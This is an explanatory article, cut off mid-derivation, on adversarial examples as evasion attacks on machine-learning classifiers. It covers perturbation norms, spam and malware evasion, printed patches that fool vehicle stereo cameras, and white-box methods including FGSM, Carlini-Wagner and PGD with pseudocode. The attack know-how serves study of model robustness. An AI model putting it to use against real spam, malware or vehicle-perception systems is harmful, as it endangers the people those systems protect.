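# Adversarial examples as evasion attacks: small perturbations, confident errors, and targeted and untargeted goals

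## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within some limit, so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. In the best-known cases, someone changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a model that labelled the picture correctly now labels it as something else. Security researchers call this an evasion attack when the aim is to deceive a model already in use. Spammers were evading mail filters with added words years before anyone tried the same on image recognition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also lists evasion attacks on speech recognition, video, text and malware detection.

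### Logits, softmax, loss and gradient

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers as input and returns one label from a fixed set of classes. For a greyscale image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits widely used in this literature, has ten classes and images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each input is a list of 784 numbers. A neural network passes the list through layers of simple arithmetic, using constants (the weights) fixed by training, and produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit.

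Logits can be any size and can be negative, so a function called softmax converts them into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises e to the power of each logit $z_i$ and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a cat the logits 2 (cat), 1 (dog) and 0 (fox). Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The model's confidence is the probability of the predicted class, here 66.5%. The margin is the gap between the cat's logit and the next highest, here 1. Now suppose someone alters the photograph so that the cat's logit drops by 1.5 and the dog's rises by 1.5.

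| Class | Logit, original | Probability | Logit, altered | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 66.5% | 0.5 | 11.1% |
| Dog | 1 | 24.5% | 2.5 | 82.1% |
| Fox | 0 | 9.0% | 0 | 6.7% |

The prediction is now "dog", with more confidence than the correct answer had before.

Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how bad an answer is. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. It is 0.41 for the original photograph and 2.20 for the altered one. The gradient of the loss lists, for each number the loss depends on, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and change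 the pixels to raise the loss. Most attacks on neural networks start from this method.

### The definition

Let $x$ be the original input, $y$ its correct class, $f$ the classifier and $r$ the perturbation, which is the change added to $x$. Then $x + r$ is an adversarial example if $f(x) = y$, $f(x + r) \neq y$, and the size of $r$ is at most some budget $\epsilon$. There are several ways to measure size, and a change that is small by one measure may be large by another. The budget stands in for the requirement that the correct class of $x + r$ is still $y$, which the formula cannot express. Without a limit, replacing a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog would count as an adversarial example.

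An adversarial perturbation is small, but it doesn't have to be the smallest that causes an error. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that named adversarial examples, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label. But Biggio and Roli (2017), in their survey *Wild Patterns*, say the main misconception about evasion attacks is that the perturbation must be minimal. Minimal perturbations are the right ones to look for when measuring how sensitive a model is. An attacker who may change the input by up to $\epsilon$ would do better to use all of that range to make the model confident in a wrong answer than to stop at the first wrong answer.

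Real attackers don't have to be subtle. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which required no optimisation or gradients. These are still evasion attacks, even though a person looking at the page might well notice the alteration. Researchers commonly study imperceptible changes, partly because such changes guarantee that the correct answer stays the same.

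### Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks on predictive models mainly by when the attacker acts and what the attacker wants. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the model during training by inserting or modifying training data or by tampering with the model's parameters. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the inputs to a deployed model. Privacy attacks also mostly target deployed models, but the attacker wants to extract information, such as whether a particular person's record was in the training data or what the model's parameters are.

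Evasion and poisoning can both make a model produce the specific errors an attacker wants, which the taxonomy calls an integrity violation. Both can also involve altered inputs. In a backdoor attack, which is a kind of poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error. An evasion attack differs because it works on a model trained in the ordinary way on clean data.

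Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most send it inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. White-box access is a strong assumption, which researchers make mostly to test how a system performs in the worst case. The term "black-box" can understate what the attacker knows. As Biggio and Roli point out, someone attacking an image classifier through its public interface still knows what the task is and that the inputs are pixels.

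An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a class the attacker chose in advance. With the cat above, either "dog" or "fox" would count as success for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack aimed at "fox" would fail if the model answered "dog".

### From spam filters to image networks

Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion attacks back to 1988 work by Kearns and Li, but *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) lists that work among the earliest studies of poisoning, since the adversary corrupts the training data. Poisoning seems the better classification, which leaves 2004 as the usual starting date for evasion attacks.

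Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs. Their filter was naive Bayes, then the standard method. It gives every word a weight according to how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights, and blocks the message if the sum passes a threshold. A spammer can exploit this by leaving the sales pitch unchanged and appending words with strongly "legitimate" weights until the sum falls below the threshold. On a test collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 without interference and all 481 once a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words per message. Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipated the additions. It missed only 93, but they built it with knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy.

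The spammer in this game knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005) objected in *Adversarial Learning* that this is rarely true in practice, and asked what an adversary could do just by sending test messages and seeing which ones got blocked. Their algorithm typically found a disguise whose cost to the adversary was at most 17% above the minimum. The median run against a naive Bayes filter, with a dictionary of 23,000 words to choose from, took about 261,000 test messages. A companion paper on the same mail data, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested a cruder approach, which was to add words to the spam. Without any feedback from the filter, adding 150 words or fewer was enough to get half of the currently blocked spam through. With test messages, 30 words were enough to get the same share through.

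All of these filters were linear, meaning they add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. For some years, nonlinear classifiers looked as if they might be safe. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study in which the most aggressive evasion strategy Šrndić and Laskov could devise got 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. According to Biggio and Roli, the strategy was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure revealed very little about how a better attack would do.

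Šrndić and Laskov also co-authored a better attack, published the same year. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 conference paper, posted online in 2017), used the gradient of the classifier's score to decide which features of an input to change. They first tested the attack on MNIST, altering a handwritten "3" until a linear classifier labelled it "7", although the result looked hardly anything like a 7. They then tested it on PDF malware. The detector counted keywords in the file's structure, and since removing objects from a PDF tends to break it, the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. A nonlinear version and neural networks were somewhat harder to evade until the attack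 included a term that pushed the altered files to resemble legitimate ones.

Szegedy and colleagues found much the same phenomenon in 2013 without thinking about security. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to interpret what deep networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label, expecting it to alter the object or its background in a meaningful way. The changes were almost invisible. Their paper made the subject famous, which is probably why so many later authors date the field from its publication and overlook the previous decade of work on spam and malware.

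### Crafted changes and random noise

A small change crafted to fool a classifier can do more damage than much larger random noise. Szegedy and colleagues showed this on MNIST, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For a linear classifier and a small neural network, they crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 that reduced accuracy on the altered digits to 0%. When they instead added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, the digits were barely readable to a person, but accuracy was still 51%.

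The 0% accuracy was built into the procedure, which kept searching on each image until the label changed. The actual finding is how little change it took. The 51% comes from an unfair comparison, because the noise is about sixteen times larger than the crafted change. The same paper has a fairer comparison, using three small networks, each trained on half of the MNIST training images. These networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered test digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised that only to between 2.2% and 2.6%, while crafted changes of the same size produced errors on every digit.

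The statistician Cosma Shalizi concluded in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* that the size of an adversarial perturbation explains very little of its effect, and that something about its structure matters instead. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" close to the original image, which an optimiser can find but random sampling would hardly ever hit.

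Likewise, words added to a spam message to evade a filter have to be chosen with that filter in mind. Lowd and Meek estimated that adding random dictionary words would make a spam message look more like spam, because spammers had been padding their mail with random words for some time and the filters had learned to treat this as a sign of spam.

The crafted changes are even smaller on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues altered pictures that AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, had labelled correctly, and it then labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, less than two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. They randomly chose which examples to print, so these aren't unusually successful cases.

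### Errors of other kinds

Every classifier makes some mistakes on unaltered inputs. One of the MNIST networks in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments got 1.54% of the test digits wrong. An adversarial example, by contrast, normally starts from an input that the model got right. Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has adversarial examples. A network can classify more than 98% of digits correctly even if, for nearly every one, some tiny change would produce a wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues found this puzzling, and suggested that adversarial inputs might be extremely rare yet close to virtually every test image, much as there are rational numbers close to every point on the number line. They said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

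Unfamiliar inputs, usually called out-of-distribution, are a separate problem. The NIST glossary applies the term to data collected at a different time from the training data, and possibly under different conditions. A classifier trained on daytime photographs may do badly at night, but nobody has searched for the night-time photograph most likely to be misclassified. An adversarial example can also be an unfamiliar input. Biggio and colleagues noticed that their gradient search could move into regions with almost no data, where the classifier's score is close to arbitrary. But an adversarial example doesn't have to look unfamiliar to a person, as the ostrich examples show.

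Some images mean nothing to a person but still get a confident label from a network. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images with evolutionary algorithms and with gradients, and called them fooling images. One example is white-noise static that a network labels as a lion; the reported confidence for such images is 99.99%. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* contrasts this work, which looks for enormous changes that leave the label the same, with work that looks for the smallest change that alters it. Under the definition above, a fooling image is not an adversarial example because it has no correct class. Any label the network could give the static would be wrong, so the fault is the network's high confidence.

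## How small a perturbation is, and how that is measured

The definition of an adversarial example limits the size of the perturbation $r$ to a budget $\epsilon$, so the meaning of that budget depends on how size is measured. Most research on images uses one of three measures, called norms. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines them for pixel values from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and the figures below use the same scale.

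### L0, L2 and L-infinity

Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the changes to the $n$ numbers that make up an image. L0 counts the changes that aren't zero, L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered image, and L-infinity is the largest single change:

$$\|r\|_0 = \#\{i : r_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \sqrt{r_1^2 + \dots + r_n^2}, \qquad \|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i|$$

L0 isn't strictly a norm, because doubling the size of every change leaves the number of changes the same, but researchers treat it as one. Papers also count changes differently. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), and Carlini and Wagner count the pixel once if any of these values changes. Others count each value separately, which can triple the figure for the same picture.

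A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 values. If every value moves by one grey level, the smallest step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, each change is 1/255, or 0.0039, on a scale of 0 to 1, and the L2 norm is $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 = 1.52$. If instead 50 pixels turn from black to white and the rest stay the same, 150 values change by 1 each, and the L2 norm is $\sqrt{150} = 12.25$.

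| Norm | Every value moves by 1/255 | 50 pixels turn from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 50,176 | 50 |
| L2 | 1.52 | 12.25 |
| L-infinity | 0.0039 | 1 |

The first change is a thousand times larger than the second when measured by L0, but eight times smaller by L2 and 255 times smaller by L-infinity.

A person could not see the first change, but a change of that size can be enough to fool a network. In what they call an extreme example, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of one grey level. The 50 white pixels would be visible against a dark background, though someone might mistake them for dust if they were scattered. None of the three norms depends on where the changed pixels are, so 50 scattered white pixels have the same norms as a solid white blob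 of 50 pixels.

L2 also grows with the size of the image. Changing every value by one grey level gives an L2 norm of 1.52 on the image above but only 0.22 on an image of 32 by 32 pixels, so an L2 norm is hard to interpret without the image size. Szegedy and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the L2 norm by the square root of the number of values. Their average distortion of 0.0065 would be an L2 norm of about 2.5 on a 224 by 224 image.

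### The smallest change, or the most damage

Researchers use these norms to pose two different problems. One is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the answer:

$$\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) \neq y$$

The other is to fix the budget and raise the loss $L$ as far as possible within it:

$$\max_r L(f(x+r), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\| \le \epsilon$$

An attack can look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, or it can fix a budget, a limit on the perturbation's size, and look for the highest loss within it. In both cases, the altered pixels must stay between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues, and Carlini and Wagner, looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. Most work on defences fixes a budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that the first approach gives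 an average or median distance over many images, and the second an average worst-case loss. Researchers who fix a budget usually report robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

If anyone could find the true smallest perturbation for every image, they could calculate robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ as the share of images that need a perturbation larger than $\epsilon$. The average size of those perturbations isn't enough to calculate it. Suppose that, on four test images, one classifier needs L-infinity changes of 1, 1, 9 and 9 grey levels before it makes a mistake, and a second needs 4 every time. The first has the higher average, 5 compared with 4, but with a budget of 2 grey levels its robust accuracy is 50% and the second's is 100%. With a budget of 5, the first still has 50% and the second has 0%.

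Researchers can rarely compute the smallest adversarial perturbation or the robust accuracy exactly. Mu and Lim (2025) note in *Get Global Guarantees* that even an MNIST digit can have more than $10^{200}$ neighbours within a perturbation budget. Researchers therefore run an attack and report what it finds. If the attack fails, Mu and Lim point out, an adversarial example may still exist. The true smallest perturbation may be smaller than the one the attack found, and the true robust accuracy may be lower than the one reported. Both errors make the model look more robust than it is, by an amount that depends on the attack.

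Success rates are also hard to compare. An attack that can enlarge the perturbation until the label changes should nearly always succeed, so the 100% success rate that Carlini and Wagner report means little without the distances. An attack with a fixed budget can fail, but fails less often with a larger budget. The model's confidence in its wrong answers isn't comparable between the two kinds of attack either, because a search for the smallest change stops at the first error.

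### Common budgets and how they look

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers with fixed budgets. They took the budgets from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the true class should stay the same. The leaderboard's image collections include CIFAR-10, with 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures in ten classes such as cats and ships, and ImageNet, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) describes how three L-infinity budgets look on CIFAR-10, and the table uses those descriptions in the corresponding rows.

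| Images | Norm | Budget | Change if spread evenly | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity | 0.3 | 77 grey levels | Obvious grey marks |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 8/255 | 8 grey levels | Much the same picture |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 16/255 | 16 grey levels | Some pictures look partly altered, others unchanged |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 32/255 | 32 grey levels | Clear alteration, in many cases a different class |
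| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | 2.3 grey levels | Little if spread out, a coloured dot if concentrated |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | 4/255 | 4 grey levels | Little or nothing |

The leaderboard limits perturbations to 8/255 in L-infinity norm or 0.5 in L2 norm on CIFAR-10, and to 4/255 in L-infinity norm on ImageNet. The two CIFAR-10 budgets overlap, but neither contains the other, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. The L2 budget allows an attacker to change a single value by 127 grey levels, while the L-infinity budget allows only 8.

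### When the norm and the eye disagree

As a stand-in for an unchanged class, and often for an invisible change, the budget can be too strict or too lax.

A norm budget is too strict when a harmless change has a large norm. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) examined two CIFAR-10 pictures that other researchers had shifted and rotated slightly. A network classified the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck, though a person would still see a dog and a horse. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the L2 norm was at least 15.83 and the L-infinity norm was at least 0.87, all far beyond any budget in the table. Weather is another such case. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) added snow to photographs and found that light snowfall optimised to cause errors did more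 harm than heavy random snowfall.

The opposite failure occurs when a perturbation with a small norm changes the true class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also made two versions of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, one with a pineapple pasted over the bird and one with invisible random noise of the same L2 norm, 19.

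To measure how often altered pictures mislead people, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label 25 pictures each. Some people saw unaltered pictures, some saw pictures altered to fool only a network, and the rest saw pictures altered, within about the same perturbation budget, to fool both a network and people.

| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to mislead people too |
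|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 of just under 5% of pixels | 95% correct | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last column shows what the budgets permit, but Sharif and colleagues note that ordinary attacks may still produce imperceptible changes. Two of their budgets are also larger than the leaderboard's. An L2 norm of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5, and an L-infinity norm of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. The L0 result is harder to dismiss, because an existing attack on the same digits changed slightly more pixels than the person who edited them by hand.

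On MNIST, L-infinity budgets can also be large enough to change which digit a person sees. Tramèr and colleagues showed altered digits to 40 people and counted an alteration as successful when at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With a budget of 0.4, 88% of the digits altered by hand met this standard. The researchers then tested a classifier that was proven to keep its answer under any change within that budget for 87% of test digits. It agreed with the human labels on only 12% of the hand-altered digits. The proof was correct, but keeping the original answer was a mistake when people now saw a different digit.

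Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argued that L-infinity was the better choice. Under both L0 and L2, two digits of different classes can be closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself, whereas the closest pairs of different digits he found had an L-infinity distance of nearly 1. But people had written those digits, and someone who sets out to change a digit's class can do it with a much smaller L-infinity change.

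A better formula for distance is unlikely to solve the problem. Sharif and colleagues tried structural similarity, a score designed to match human judgements of image quality, where 1 means identical. The horse and its slightly shifted copy scored only 0.36, while a portrait of the actress Judi Dench and a copy with her face replaced by Daniel Craig's scored 0.95. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a perfect distance is as hard as perfect classification. If some distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone with one labelled example of each class could classify a new image without error by assigning it the class of the nearest example.

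### Whether real attackers need small changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, raised the more basic objection that few real attackers have any reason to keep their changes small. They sorted attackers by what each one must preserve. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will put up with cropping or a thick border as long as they can watch the fight. A spammer can write any message that carries the advertisement. A thief trying to fool a stolen phone's face recognition can show it anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where the attacker needed an input that nobody could distinguish from the original, and did not find a compelling example.

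The usual example in the literature is a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing signs even when there is no attacker.

Carlini and colleagues concede much of this. (Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers.) They call the norm-bounded attacker highly limited and a poor match for real threats, but defend it as a test case because anyone can check whether a defence passes. They mainly argue that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, who have more freedom. They also give a reason to search for worst cases even when there is no attacker. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million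 random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search might find it.

The argument about realistic attackers seems right for someone who uploads an image file, since that person controls every pixel and can make small changes as well as larger ones. It is weaker for someone who puts up a poster and can't control individual pixels in the camera. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and a model with that robustness could still fail on the cropped boxing match. Gilmer and colleagues' objection therefore applies mainly to papers that present a good score as evidence of security.

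### Text, malware and physical objects

Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by one grey level, because an attacker has to add, delete or replace whole characters or words. Counting the changed words is a form of L0, but a small count doesn't guarantee that the meaning is preserved. Adding "not" to a film review changes one word and can reverse the verdict. Where the text has a correct label, such as favourable or unfavourable, the attacker has to preserve whatever makes that label correct. A spammer only has to make sure the reader still gets the advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier spam research from their criticism because it limited the number of changes and gave a realistic reason for the limit.

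Altered malware must still run and do its damage. Some papers on defending malware detectors also limit how many of the detector's features the attacker may change. Gilmer and colleagues find this limit implausible, because malware authors can rewrite their code in any way that keeps it working, and some already encrypt the harmful part and randomise the routine that decrypts it. For network traffic, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) kept features such as the packet rate within the range that researchers had observed for a given class of traffic, so that the altered traffic would still behave like real traffic.

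An attacker who alters a physical object doesn't control how the camera captures it. The change has to survive printing and then work from different distances and angles and in different light. Researchers test this by moving the camera or the object. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), a robot vehicle with two cameras drove towards a pair of printed patches, from 10 metres away to 2 metres, and took about 144 pairs of pictures in each test. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) wrapped a camouflage texture around an object so that it would work from several sides. An attacker can also tamper with the camera instead of the scene. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) reports that a scratch on one lens of a stereo camera distorted its depth readings even though the other lens was clean.

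### Striped patterns and stereo cameras

Cars and robots often use stereo cameras, which are two cameras side by side, to judge distance. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other. If the shift is $d$ pixels, the distance is

$$z = \frac{f \times B}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length and $B$ is the gap between the cameras. Nearby objects shift more. On a pattern that repeats every $s$ pixels, however, shifts of $d$, $d + s$ and $d - s$ all match about equally well. If the software picks a shift half as large as the true one, the object appears twice as far away.

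In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) exploited this weakness with a printed patch. They began with simulations, inserting patches into street scenes and running RAFT-Stereo, a neural network that estimates depth. A patch with a simple repeating texture, 7 metres away, had almost no effect on the estimate, which was 7.1 metres. When they separated the repeats with a grid of blank gaps, the estimate rose to 14.1 metres. They then optimised the texture and the gaps together, aiming to make the patch seem infinitely far away.

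For the physical test, Xing and colleagues printed the patch at 0.891 by 1.26 metres on A3 sheets and fixed it to a white board. They photographed the board with a phone from two positions 30 centimetres apart, and the networks generally overestimated its distance. The errors were smaller than in simulation, which they attribute to changes in the light and to taking the two pictures separately. The patch also disrupted the readings of an Intel RealSense D435i, a commercial depth camera, including when they rotated it. They show these physical results as depth maps and give no errors in metres, so the 14.1-metre figure is evidence only about the simulation.

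The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes newer work with the opposite effect. A team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it appear closer than it was, enough to trigger automatic braking. The university doesn't give the size of the error. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. Rampazzi points out that ordinary striped objects such as fences can cause the error without an attacker. Those cases aren't adversarial examples, because nobody altered anything on purpose.

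These changes are large. The printed patch is more than a metre long, with a high-contrast pattern that anyone nearby would see, and many of its pixels change by a large part of the brightness range. It might count as small only under the L0 norm, when the board fills a small part of the picture. But a depth attack doesn't need a small budget to keep the correct answer the same, because printing stripes on a board doesn't change its distance from the camera.

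## White-box attacks: finding the perturbation with gradients

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient for every pixel with one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses. But the gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. Because the loss is not linear in the pixel values, a direction that raises it at first may stop doing so as the changes grow. The main attacks differ in how many gradients they compute and which function they differentiate.

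### The penalty method

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest perturbation that would make a network give a chosen label $l$. An optimiser can't work directly with the requirement $f(x+r) = l$, because an image either meets it or doesn't, and nothing shows whether a change has brought the image any closer. They replaced the requirement with a penalty:

$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x_i + r_i \le 1$$

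The loss is low when the network gives $l$ a high probability, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily changes to the image are penalised. For a given image, label and value of $c$, the attack runs a version of L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, that keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. It repeats this with other values of $c$ and returns the image closest to the original that the network labels $l$, among those it has found.

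If $c$ is too high, the image hardly changes and keeps its old label. If $c$ is too low, the image gets the new label but changes more than necessary. The best value is the highest one that still produces the new label. (The paper specifies the lowest, which seems to be a slip, since a lower $c$ in this formula allows a larger perturbation.) The method would find the smallest perturbation if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the result is an approximation. The method is also slow, because every value of $c$ needs a full optimisation.

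### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wanted an attack cheap enough to run constantly during training. Theirs computes one gradient. If $g$ is the gradient at the original image, the loss nearby is roughly $L(x) + \sum_i g_i r_i$. When no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, this sum is largest if every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

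$$r = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

Suppose an image has three pixels, the loss gradient at those pixels is 0.5, −0.2 and 0.01, and the L-infinity budget is 0.1. The attack changes the pixels by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, which should raise the loss by about 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.01) = 0.071. The third pixel contributes almost nothing to this increase but moves as far as the first, because an L-infinity budget limits only the size of the change to each pixel.

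The method takes an image, its correct class and a budget, and returns an altered image without checking whether the classifier's label has changed. For a linear classifier with two classes, no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same step to work. With the same budget, one of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

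One long gradient step works poorly when the attacker wants a particular label. Carlini and Wagner tested this on Inception v3 with randomly chosen target labels. A single step produced the target label for only 2% of images, even though they tried different step lengths for each image. When they took many short steps and recomputed the gradient after each one, they succeeded on 99%.

### Projected gradient descent

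The attack with many short steps became the standard one under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It climbs the loss, which is the same as descending the negative of the loss.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\right)\right)$$

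where $\alpha$ is the length of the step and $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ is the projection, which moves any image that has left the budget to the nearest image inside it. In full, for an L-infinity budget:

```
input: image x, correct class y, budget ε, step α,
       number of steps T, number of restarts R
best ← x
repeat R times:
    z ← x + random noise between −ε and ε in every value
    z ← clip z to between 0 and 1
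    repeat T times:
        g ← gradient of loss(f(z), y) with respect to z
        z ← z + α · sign(g)
        z ← clip each value to between x − ε and x + ε
        z ← clip each value to between 0 and 1
        if loss(f(z), y) > loss(f(best), y): best ← z
return best
```

For L-infinity, the projection clips each value separately. With a budget of 8 grey levels, a pixel that started at 100 and has reached 109 goes back to 108. For L2, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. The step size and the number of steps have to suit the budget. Ten steps of 2 grey levels can move a pixel 20 levels, enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16. Ten steps of half a level can move it only 5 levels from its starting value, so it can't reach the limit of 8.

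PGD uses random restarts because a search may stop at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The searches ended at maxima that were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could still exist.

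The conjecture has held up fairly well for the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained. They reported 47.04% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network, and a much broader set of attacks later reduced it only to 44.04%. The conjecture did not hold for many defences built by others, against which PGD often failed badly.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to looking for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label $t$. Their L2 attack minimises

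$$\|r\|_2^2 + c \cdot h(x+r), \qquad h(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The structure is the same as in the penalty method, except that $c$ now multiplies the second term, so a larger $c$ pushes the image harder towards the target label. The important change is that $h$ uses logits instead of probabilities. It measures how far the target class is behind the leading class.

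In the earlier example, the cat photograph has logits 2 (cat), 1 (dog) and 0 (fox). If the target is "dog", the dog is behind by 1, so $h = 1$. In the altered photograph, with logits 0.5, 2.5 and 0, the dog leads by 2. If $\kappa$ (kappa) is 0, $h$ is now at its minimum of 0, so only the distance term can still improve, which pulls the image back towards the original until the dog barely leads. If $\kappa$ is 5, $h$ is −2, and the attack can keep lowering it until the dog leads by 5. Under softmax, a lead of 5 means odds of $e^5$, or about 148 to 1, over the next class. Kappa sets how far past the boundary the image has to go, and a higher value generally requires a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner used 0 when they measured distances.

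The pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after every step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because the image is no longer where the optimiser left it. Putting the clipping inside the formula has a different drawback. A pixel that has gone well past 1 has a gradient of zero, so nothing brings it back. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as a function of a new variable $w_i$:

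$$x_i + r_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right)$$

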